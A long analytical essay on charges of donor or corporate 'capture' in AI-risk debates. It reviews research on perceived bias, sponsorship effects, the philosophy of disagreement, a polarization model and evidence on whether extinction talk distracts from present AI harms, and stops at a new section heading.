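In September 1982, militiamen killed civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila in Beirut, and American television discussed at length how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of this coverage. 68 students had described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the same broadcasts favoured the other side.

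The groups also remembered the broadcasts differently. Pro-Arab students said that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the groups still disagreed about how fair the programmes were. Someone who thinks the truth lies almost entirely on one side will find an even-handed report slanted, just as someone whose baseline is 90 per cent audits will see a slant in an equal split of the institute's budget. Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side, so expertise may not protect specialists from the same reaction.

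The pro-Israel group may have been partly right, since neutral students gave an average rating of 3.8, which suggests that the coverage leaned somewhat against Israel. But the better-informed neutrals gave ratings midway between those of the two groups. The effect also seems to depend on strong feelings. Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency to see hostile bias in pilot studies using articles about the 1980 US presidential election, and few of those participants cared much about either candidate. Scores of later experiments and surveys have found the effect in other disputes and other countries.

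People are worse at noticing bias in themselves than in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to let self-interest shape judgements about the common good. On a nine-point scale, the students gave their own susceptibility an average rating of 5.31 and that of the average American 6.75. Students at a selective university might be right to think they are less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 others to compare themselves with their classmates. The average ratings were closer, at 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and the difference was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The researchers found a gap again among 76 travellers at San Francisco airport.

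Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because the students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates or to fear public speaking less. People notice those failings in themselves. They rarely notice their own biases, yet they look for them by introspection and take finding none as a good sign. A director who looks inward for the grant's influence and finds none has therefore learned little, as has an accuser who finds no factional loyalty in themselves.

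Lee Ross co-wrote both of these papers, so results from other researchers are especially useful evidence. *I AM Being Fair* reports three studies of personal conflicts in which people thought their own views were fair and their opponents' views were biased. In the last study, the researcher explained to participants how liking someone distorts judgement and asked them to correct for it, but they failed to.

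In a much larger test, reported in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) asked 870 Americans what had shaped the views of each candidate's supporters. The researchers subtracted ratings for influences such as propaganda and self-interest from ratings for influences such as careful thought and knowledge of the facts. Supporters of Trump and Clinton gave their own side an average score of +1.24 and the other side −3.00, a very large difference by the usual standards of psychology.

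Undecided voters gave both groups negative scores, −1.93 for Trump's supporters and −1.52 for Clinton's. If their answers are a rough standard, partisans rated their opponents a little over one point too low and their allies about three points too high. Undecided voters may have been cynical, so the comparison is weak evidence. But it suggests that people who suspect the institute's staff may overrate those they trust more than they underrate the staff.

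A charge of capture is a claim about someone's interests, and people seem to overestimate how much interests sway others. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner tested this in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998). *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) describes experiments in which college students' plans to give blood did not depend on whether they would be paid, and their opinions of a campus ban on beer kegs did not depend on how it would affect their social lives. In both cases, the students expected self-interest to sway their peers. However, the experiments measured only plans and opinions, and people may misjudge how money would affect what they do.

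Disagreement also affects which motives people suspect. Reeder, Pryor and colleagues (2005), in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, asked Americans and Canadians why President Bush had gone to war in Iraq. Opponents of the war attributed more selfish motives to him than its supporters did. The survey can't show which group was right about his motives.

Once people think an opponent is biased, they treat the opponent differently. Kennedy and Pronin studied this in *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008). According to Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, a summary of the experiments, participants first read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was, and the extremity of her position made no significant difference.

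Other participants said how they would deal with a senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Some had read a profile that described the senator as prone to bias, and others had read one that described the senator as objective. Nearly all preferred cooperation, but those who had read about a biased senator were more willing to attack the senator's credibility and less inclined to listen. Participants also thought that opponents who behaved aggressively were more biased than those who cooperated. Kennedy and Pronin call this a spiral because each side's reaction gives the other more reason to think its opponent is biased.

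At the institute, the spiral might start when the accuser publicly calls the director the donor's puppet. The director then stops releasing budget drafts, and the accuser takes the secrecy as confirmation. But the senator was hypothetical, and the experiments can't show how often real disputes develop this way.

### What money does to published conclusions

It is still reasonable to be suspicious of money. The best evidence on its effects comes from medicine, where researchers can compare large numbers of trials. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often.

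Standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). So finding no flaw in a sponsored study doesn't show that the sponsor had no effect. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival or leave an unwelcome result unpublished, and the studies it does publish may still look sound.

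The recipients may not notice any influence. Pronin reports that doctors recognize that gifts from drug companies affect other doctors but think they themselves resist. When the institute's staff sincerely deny that the grant affected them, an accuser can reasonably reply that people in their position usually can't tell. The same reply applies to the staff in the mirror case.

However, the Cochrane figures describe groups of studies and are a poor guide to any one researcher. Suppose 50 of 100 unsponsored studies reach favourable conclusions. At the rate Lundh and colleagues found, 67 of 100 sponsored studies would. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, and only ever pushed conclusions in the sponsor's favour, 50 of those 67 would have been favourable anyway. Someone who picked one of the 67 and said the sponsor's money had decided its conclusion would be wrong about three times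 out of four.

Sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference, since companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work, much as a donor may pick a like-minded institute. A drug company also profits from a favourable trial, while a foundation that worries about loss of control, or about discrimination, may gain only the satisfaction of seeing its views prevail. Grants could therefore affect AI priorities less than sponsorship affects drug trials. They could also affect them more, because no trial protocol limits how far a donor's preferences can spread. AI companies that fund research on their own products are more like drug companies than foundations are.

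People can have a stake in a conclusion without receiving a grant. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues in a Boston University research group argue that company leaders believe their own hype because they gain when everyone else believes it. They say that incentives also mislead critics of AI, especially academics, writers and artists whose income and status it threatens. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

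Taxi drivers also know a lot about taxis, and Kumar and colleagues accept that the people with the most to lose often have the most expertise. Ignoring everyone with a stake would mean ignoring many people who understand the subject. Kumar and colleagues accuse the critics of motivated reasoning, but they avoid Bulverism by also answering the critics' arguments about reliability, energy use and copyright. They disclose that a foundation grant helped support the essay.

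### Can disagreement itself be evidence?

Suppose an accuser knows nothing about a grant, only that competent staff read the same results on models that evade oversight and reached a conclusion the accuser finds absurd. Philosophers disagree about whether the accuser may infer that something has distorted the staff's judgement.

David Christensen's Independence principle requires people to set aside their own reasoning about a disputed question when they judge how reliable an opponent is on it. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, repeats Christensen's example of a school music contest. A listener thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man in the next seat, who turns out to be Aksel's father, thinks the opposite. Under the principle, the listener can discount the father's opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, which is a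 reason that doesn't depend on who played better. But the listener can't discount it because Kirsten was obviously better, since the same reasoning could be used to dismiss anyone who disagreed, including a much better judge of music.

By this principle, an accuser who thinks the results on evasion are weak can't treat the staff's acceptance of them as a sign of capture. The accuser has to ask how reliable the staff would look to someone who had not yet formed a view of the results. The staff's training and their record on earlier findings would be relevant, and so would the grant, which matters here in the same way as being Aksel's father. If none of this gives the accuser a reason to discount the staff, and they otherwise seem about as well placed to judge as the accuser, Christensen would say the accuser should become substantially less sure that the results are weak. The same applies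 in the mirror case to someone who thinks the findings on discrimination are weak.

Even an independent reason for suspicion may not be enough to show that an opponent is biased. Ballantyne imagines that Aksel's father is also a professional contest judge, specially trained to avoid favouritism. The institute might have a rule that keeps donors and fundraisers out of budget decisions. Ballantyne suspects that people seldom look for such safeguards in their opponents because they already expect to find bias. They also tend to trust their own sense of being objective.

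Ballantyne compares them to a pilot at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can impair her judgement while everything still seems clear to her. She needs an oxygen detector to trust her fuel calculations, because redoing them won't help. He concludes that people often lack good reason to dismiss opponents as biased, and should hold some of their controversial views less firmly.

Adam Elga also thinks people should give weight to the views of opponents whom they would otherwise regard as equally good judges. But in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) he argues that many moral and political disputes leave no neutral way to decide who qualifies. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about connected questions, such as whether human beings have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. If Ann sets aside only the question of abortion, Beth's answers to the connected questions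 still make her seem unreliable to Ann. If Ann sets aside the connected questions too, she has too little left to judge Beth's moral reasoning by. Elga concludes that Ann need not treat Beth as an equally good judge of the matter.

Disputes over AI risk priorities are often tangled in this way. The accuser and the staff may disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether a model that evades oversight in a test would do so in use, which experts to believe, and how to weigh present harms against possible future ones. If the accuser sets all of these disagreements aside, they may have no neutral way to rate the staff's judgement about priorities. If Elga is right, neither side then has a duty to move towards the other's view.

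But this doesn't help the accuser show capture. Having no neutral reason to think the staff reliable is different from having a reason to think a donor steered them. And much of the evidence about the donor doesn't depend on the dispute over AI. People who disagree completely about AI can agree on whether a grant agreement contains a condition, or whether a draft budget is older than the grant.

In *Disagreement and the Burdens of Judgment*, Thomas Kelly (2013) objects instead that Independence tells people to ignore relevant evidence. When the evidence for a conclusion is overwhelming, someone who knows that evidence and still rejects the conclusion has shown poor judgement. Ballantyne discusses the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's example of clever Flat Earth Society members who have seen the photographs taken from space. It would be strange to set those photographs aside before deciding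 how far to trust these people about the shape of the Earth. Kelly thinks that someone who has read the evidence correctly may be entitled to remain more confident than someone who has misread it.

Both people usually think they are the one who read the evidence correctly. Ballantyne accepts the reasoning about the Flat Earth Society but thinks that people rarely have such powerful evidence in the disputes they care about. Results on models that evade oversight are less conclusive than photographs of the Earth from space, and informed researchers differ over them. If the staff had relied on results that were plainly fabricated or contained an elementary arithmetic error, the accuser could fairly count this against their judgement. The same would apply to staff who moved money to discrimination audits because of a study with such an error.

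Even then, the staff could have made an honest mistake. Kelly's objection gives people a good reason to argue about the results, but a much weaker one to argue about the grant. Christensen's principle is the better working rule for charges of capture, because an accuser has to show why the staff changed their minds, and their being wrong is only weak evidence of the reason.

### How distrust drives groups apart

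People who ignore the Independence principle may divide a community even if everyone in it is honest. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) gives the example of Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Most doctors think that a short course of antibiotics cures it and that longer courses don't help patients who remain ill. A minority diagnose "chronic Lyme" and prescribe antibiotics for much longer. Each group discounts the other's research. The majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority reply that industry interests have swayed the majority's leading researchers. The minority's patients suspect insurance companies that don't want to pay for long treatments.

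This is a charge of capture, and O'Connor and Weatherall accept that it may be true of a few researchers. But they think most doctors on both sides want to know the truth and help their patients. To find out how such people could stay divided, they built a computer model of a community that shares its evidence openly.

Agents in the model choose repeatedly between two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Agents above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times and report the results to everyone. Agents below 0.5 choose A, so nobody learns anything new from them. After each round, all agents revise their confidence.

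An agent trusts a report less when it comes from someone with different beliefs. Let E be the reported result, d the difference between the two agents' confidence in B, and m the distrust parameter, which sets how quickly trust falls as d grows. If P(E) is the probability that the listener would have given to the result before hearing the report, the listener now gives it

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)).

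If the two agree exactly, d is 0 and the listener treats the result as certain. Once d × m reaches 1, P′(E) equals P(E), and the report has no effect. With m at 2, agents ignore anyone whose confidence differs from theirs by 0.5 or more. With m at 3, a difference of about 0.33 is enough. The listener then applies Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' theorem for uncertain evidence:

P′(B) = P(B | E) × P′(E) + P(B | not E) × (1 − P′(E)).

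Here B is the claim that action B is better. The rule averages what the listener would conclude if the result were real and what they would conclude if it were not, weighted by how much they trust the report.

An analyst at the institute might give a probability of 0.40 to the claim that loss-of-control tests protect the public better than audits do. A colleague then reports a result that has a 0.8 chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. An analyst who fully trusted the report would move to 0.57. With m at 2, the analyst moves to 0.50 if the colleague's confidence in the claim is 0.60, and stays at 0.40 if it is 0.95. The numbers would be the same for an analyst who doubted the value of audits and heard from a colleague who believed in them.

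O'Connor and Weatherall also describe a version in which agents treat a report from someone whose beliefs are far enough from their own as evidence against what it seems to show. There, the analyst's credence would fall to 0.38 after hearing from the colleague whose credence is 0.95. An accuser does something similar by counting a favourable review of the institute as further proof of capture.

In the version where agents merely ignored distant colleagues, O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 2 to 20 agents and values of m from 0 to 3. When m was 0, every community reached consensus, usually the correct one. Across all settings, 40 per cent of runs ended with everyone believing the truth, 10 per cent with everyone wrong, and 50 per cent in stable polarization, with some agents almost certain that B was better and the rest preferring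 A.

They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the choice of settings affects them. They also count a run as polarized if a single agent holds out against all the others, so it doesn't follow that half the runs produced two large camps. The trends are more informative. Higher values of m led to more polarization and, where communities polarized, to a larger share of agents with the false belief.

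The gap can widen even when both sides learn from the same result. In one example from the model, an agent at 0.6 tries B, gets good results and rises to 0.88. Another agent, who started at 0.3 and partly distrusts the report, rises only to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the difference between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will trust the first agent's next report less. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a follow-up to the model, points out that every agent also treats their own evidence as certain.

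The model can show the harm in distrusting others because they disagree, but it is a limited guide to disputes about capture. Its agents always report honestly, so distrust can only do harm. If a donor had paid for some of the reports and dictated their contents, ignoring those reports would help. The agents also want the same thing, whereas people who disagree about AI risk priorities often differ in their values. And the model can't show which side of that dispute is stuck with the worse option, since its designers decided in advance that B was better.

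An accuser who discounts only donor-funded reports can still learn from researchers who favour loss-of-control tests but take no money from the donor, while one who discounts everyone who favours such tests will ignore most of the people who produce evidence about them. The same applies to an accuser who discounts everyone who favours discrimination audits. The amount of discounting matters too. When O'Connor and Weatherall set m at 1, agents gave less weight to people who disagreed with them but never ignored anyone completely. Those communities always reached agreement, though they took two or three times as long as communities without distrust.

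## The charge from the ethics side

In May 2023, the heads of leading AI companies and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A month later Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of such warnings, dismissed them as a diversion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and invested heavily in it before warning about its dangers.

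### The case against extinction talk

The charge can hold even if an executive sincerely fears extinction. Talking about that fear can still help the company, because a warning that a product might one day overpower humanity also advertises how powerful the product is. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives" of this kind are "not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues also cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote in 2024 that companies use existential risk to present themselves as safety-minded while deflecting attention from the harm they do now.

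A company can also promise to be careful with a future model at little cost, whereas a rule about the hiring tools it already sells would cost it money this year. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls that year's talk of existential risk "speculative ideology" and says governments should first deal with lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying in 2025 that the real danger is "already in the hands of a few companies". Kayser-Bril makes a similar complaint about company executives.

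Other critics are more concerned with who sets the agenda. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical issues that some of the most influential international AI initiatives focus on. It attributes this gap to a convergence of power, private interests and geopolitics. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 media articles, which found that journalists quoted corporate figures far more than anyone else and that no one from civil society was among the 25 most quoted. In another study they cite, company representatives supplied 67 per cent of the quotations in the *New York Times*'s AI coverage and civil society 6 per cent.

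Another version of the charge is that wealthy sympathizers have used grants to turn one movement's worry into a government priority. The movement is effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many safety researchers have a background in it, as Häggström (2024) acknowledges in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The sums are large. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, received over $600 million. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites that figure alongside Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety and a California bill on catastrophic risk. The paper argues that so much interest needs a correspondingly strong argument, and it disputes one of the two main arguments on offer. This is a criticism of the reasoning, not evidence that money influenced anyone. Co-authorship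 patterns, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses to study the two fields, wouldn't supply that evidence either, because like-minded people write papers together with or without a common donor. The ethics side has philanthropic backers as well. Birhane and colleagues list the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate among the funders of the laboratory behind their study.

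### Four claims in one

The charge combines four claims, and people often offer evidence for one as though it supported the others.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction talk diverts attention | People who hear more about extinction care less about present harms, or officials and editors give those harms less time | Concern about both rises together |
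| Extinction talk diverts resources | Funders give less to work on present harms than they would have given otherwise | Such funding keeps pace, or falls for an unrelated reason |
| Somebody benefits | Companies gain investment, influence or lighter rules when extinction dominates the debate | The same talk brings them costlier rules |
| The beneficiary brought it about | Companies or donors promoted the topic for their own gain, and the debate would otherwise have gone differently | The topic spread without them, or they tried to suppress it |

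Häggström explains why the first two claims could be true or false. If society has a fixed amount of attention for the effects of AI, more attention to safety leaves less for ethics. But alarm about extinction might make people pay more attention to AI's effects in general, and if enough of that extra attention goes to ethics, the ethics side ends up better off.

The complaint that extinction talk "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", which Häggström quotes, could mean that present harms get less coverage or that they get a smaller share of it. A critic also has to say which. Suppose that 40 out of 50 news stories about AI risks concern present harms one year, and 60 out of 150 do the next. Present harms have gained 20 stories, but their share has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, so these figures would refute the first claim and support the second.

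### What happens to public concern

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

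The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the distraction claim were true of these readers, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

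One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). In the third experiment, which used the same question with a larger sample, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's title is firmer than their results section, which is the better guide. There they describe the effects on immediate harms as mixed and report no consistent evidence of distraction.

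The finding is hard to blame on sympathy for the safety side. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that welcomes the result, criticizes Hoes for contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom" when she announced it, and concludes that any bias she had was against the safety side. An earlier experiment by Friedrich, which Häggström cites, also found that people who had first read about safety concerns were more supportive of action on the ethics side's problems.

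Still, five headlines are a poor substitute for years of coverage. Participants could rate every harm as serious, so they didn't have to choose between them. The experiments also added extinction stories without removing any others, whereas an editor who runs one may have to drop a story about a discriminatory hiring tool. The data support little more than Hoes's claim, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

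Campaigners also have reason to doubt that extinction holds the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction can't be drawing much lasting attention away from other issues, at least among the general public.

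### Officials, journalists and funders

But the ethics side worries mostly about people with power, few of whom take online surveys. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute in passing, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but that the questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open.

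The first attempt to answer those questions is now mostly of historical interest. In December 2023, Grunewald compared several measures of attention to the ethics side before and after that spring's wave of extinction warnings. Swoboda and colleagues report that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady, and that ethics organizations were still receiving grants. Ethics-side advocates had kept gaining followers on Twitter, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

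Häggström thinks the data point clearly to a net gain for AI ethics that year, but he warns that too much else changed to tell what caused it. ChatGPT had just raised interest in everything about AI, and the ethics side might have gained even more without the extinction warnings. Grants can also take months to arrange, so a change in funders' priorities might not have shown up by December. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

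Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument itself, which they reconstructed from articles and interviews as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it has these four effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. For each effect, they asked whether it had occurred, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

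They find little support for any of the three steps. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Overall, they judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported".

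That verdict is fair to the popular versions of the argument, but it rests on examples. Newsom's veto shows how one politician treated one bill, not how many hours legislators and their staff spent on it instead of something else. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on Grunewald's data, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the examples. They are weakest on Britain's summit. They accept that it emphasized existential risk but think this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. But companies sell the same biased software in many countries, so discrimination could have had an equally good claim to a place on the agenda.

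*Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by AI committees in American states with research on human–computer interaction and related fields. Misinformation came up in 44 per cent of the reports and 46 per cent of the papers. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 13 per cent of the reports and 57 per cent of the papers. No committee discussed AI pursuing goals of its own, though 48 per cent of the papers did. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists also concentrate on tangible effects on society, such as misinformation, misuse, and economic and environmental damage.

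These figures would be very surprising if extinction talk had taken over American state politics or the news. They don't refute *Mapping*'s complaint about a visibility gap, because that complaint is about international initiatives. They also don't test for diversion, because they compare one kind of document with another instead of following the same bodies over time.

There is even less evidence about money. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that funders spend $350–600 million a year on AI for international development, and its researchers know of no major funder that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Even the newest public-interest commitments, such as Current AI and Humanity AI, fund awareness of AI's harms but not checks on particular systems. *Open Veins* also cites an analysis of two decades of European Union research funding, which found that less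 than a third of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics.

Some of this neglect must have other causes. Most of those two decades came before 2023, when extinction became a mainstream political topic, and a funder can fail to ask for audits without having thought about extinction. But none of these figures shows what would have happened to ethics funding if safety funding hadn't grown. Finding out would require comparing the same funders' grants over several years and asking their grantmakers what they turned down.

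### Who gains, and who made it happen

Companies probably do gain something from talking about safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed OpenAI's website and publications and found that safety vocabulary grew fivefold in 2023–2024. The website also grouped neighbouring concerns into a single "AI safety" narrative. A company benefits from choosing the term others use to discuss its conduct, and critics are right to notice this. But "safety" in these texts also covers usage rules and committees, so the growth doesn't measure how much OpenAI talked about extinction. The growth would also have occurred if OpenAI's staff had become more worried, or if regulators had started asking more questions.

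Not all AI companies behave as the charge implies. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions, which is close to the ethics side's position. If extinction talk suited all AI companies, he had little reason to discourage it. A critic could reply that extinction talk suits only companies that expect strict rules to shut out rivals, and that Meta, which was giving models away, expected such rules to hurt it. That narrower claim is better because it specifies which companies should want the topic raised.

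Swoboda and colleagues add two more difficulties. The first is that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. The second is a 2024 complaint by whistleblowers that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which suggests the company was trying to keep the subject quiet. A company may want to discuss distant dangers in public and hide immediate ones, but a critic who claims this needs documents showing that it was the plan. So far the critics' case rests mainly on public statements and visible interests, which are enough to justify looking for such documents.

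### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues have produced the ethics side's most systematic evidence of company influence, so it matters how they chose their 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection of articles that experts had shared in a private forum. Every article in that collection concerned capture, so none of the 25 could be labeled "no capture".

The other 75 came from a wider search. The researchers searched Google News for coverage around four events: the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. This gave 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, for reliability, and only those with titles containing certain words, such as "openai", "musk", "antitrust" or "regulat-", which left 683. They judged those titles by hand, kept 181 and sampled 75 of them. For these articles,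 the coders could answer "no capture", and they did so for 11, or 15 per cent.

The results depended heavily on how the articles were found. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The "revolving door", where people move between government and the companies it oversees, appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. Only the Reuters figures are useful for judging how common these practices are in ordinary reporting.

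Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label if one of them still thought the evidence was insufficient. This is a legitimate way to reach agreement, but they disagreed so much at the start that a team with different views could well have reached a total other than 249.

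The definitions are also broad. Any lobbying counts, as does any breach of privacy or copyright law by a company, whether or not it changed a regulator's decision. On Carpenter and Moss's definition, neither is capture unless it has moved policy away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues warn that sampling and changes in Reuters' reporting may have affected the findings, and that the results can't show whether the mechanisms influence regulation. But they conclude that the findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and ask policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which is more than a count of news reports can support.

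The coders recorded in their own words the arguments that people in the articles used to justify capture, then grouped these into 11 recurring narratives. The most interesting result for the distraction claim is that none of the narratives is about extinction, even though one group of articles comes from the months around Britain's summit on AI safety. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and competitiveness. Coders may have filed some talk of superhuman machines under "hyping technologies", or passed over it because it took up space on the agenda without justifying anything. Even so, the companies in this sample look like ordinary businesses resisting ordinary rules, which is a serious charge but a different one from using talk of extinction as a distraction.

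### When diversion would be justified

Häggström thinks that whether existential risk from AI is real matters more than whether safety crowds out ethics. Whittaker has called that risk a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on it is wasted even if the ethics side lost no funding. But if the risk is substantial, moving some money away from work on present harms may be what the public needs. Grunewald came to a similar conclusion and thought that agreement about the size of the risks would end the argument over distraction.

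The distraction claim is true in both versions of the institute example, because each assumes that half the budget moved from the old priority to the new one. That alone doesn't show that the public was worse off.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* does address the size of the risk. It argues that people should now think near-term catastrophe less likely, because in 60 years of AI research nobody has observed recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly building better AI systems) or strategic misalignment, while job losses and concentrated power are plain to see. The argument has the right form, but most of those 60 years are weak evidence. The computers of 1980 would have shown no sign of either danger whether or not much more capable systems are dangerous. Only the years in which such signs could have appeared provide much evidence, and the paper's data end in 2025.

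Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent might still disagree about whether today's tests reduce it, or about what society owes to people AI is harming now. A donor could also push spending on a real danger well beyond what the danger warrants. Häggström, who says his own heart is on the safety side, sometimes strays from the question himself. He finds the ethicists' counterarguments weak and suggests that some of them dismiss existential risk because their politics leads them to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups. He labels this speculation, but an explanation of why opponents are wrong can't show that they are.

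### Which versions can fail

The claim that extinction headlines make the public care less about present harms is testable, and the evidence so far mostly contradicts it. The claims about officials and funders can also be tested, provided critics name the body, the period and the measure. They become impossible to disprove if a critic responds to each unfavourable result by saying the diversion happens somewhere else, first among officials rather than the public, and then in "the discourse" rather than among officials.

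*Humanity in the Age of AI* takes a firm view but leaves it open to revision by asking for "concrete, replicable evidence" of dangerous capabilities and failures. Anyone can test *Mapping*'s claim of a visibility gap by comparing the harms in the research literature with those on a summit's agenda. The paper's explanation for the gap, a convergence of power and private interests, is harder to test because it would fit almost any agenda unless someone specifies whose interests changed which item.

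The categories that Birhane and colleagues use could lead a coder to mistake disagreement for capture. A company that exaggerates what AI can do is "hyping technologies", and one that plays down the dangers is "undermining risks". Hype is defined as claims made without evidence, so a warning backed by evidence would not count. But a coder who was sure that no evidence of extreme danger could exist would have to count every such warning as hype, and might count every reassurance as an attempt to play down harm.

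Émile Torres, a critic of the safety side, goes further, according to Häggström. In Häggström's account, Torres argues that nobody should trust safety researchers who call for a slowdown, because they share their intellectual ancestry with the people who want to race ahead and will join the race as soon as they think they have learned to control AI. Häggström is an opponent and may not put the argument as Torres would, though he admits that the heads of the leading AI companies endorse safety while racing each other. Nobody can check the prediction that safety researchers will join the race until those researchers believe they can control AI. Until then, anyone who accepts the argument can take a researcher's support for faster development as confirmation and dismiss opposition to it as temporary.

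## The charge from the safety side

People on the safety side mostly accuse their own allies of capture. Some say that campaigners who took up the issues of jobs, child safety or bias have let other causes take over the agenda. This is the strong form of the dilution claim. Others say that safety researchers who work for AI companies, or take money from them, have come to share the companies' views.

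### An argument about a word

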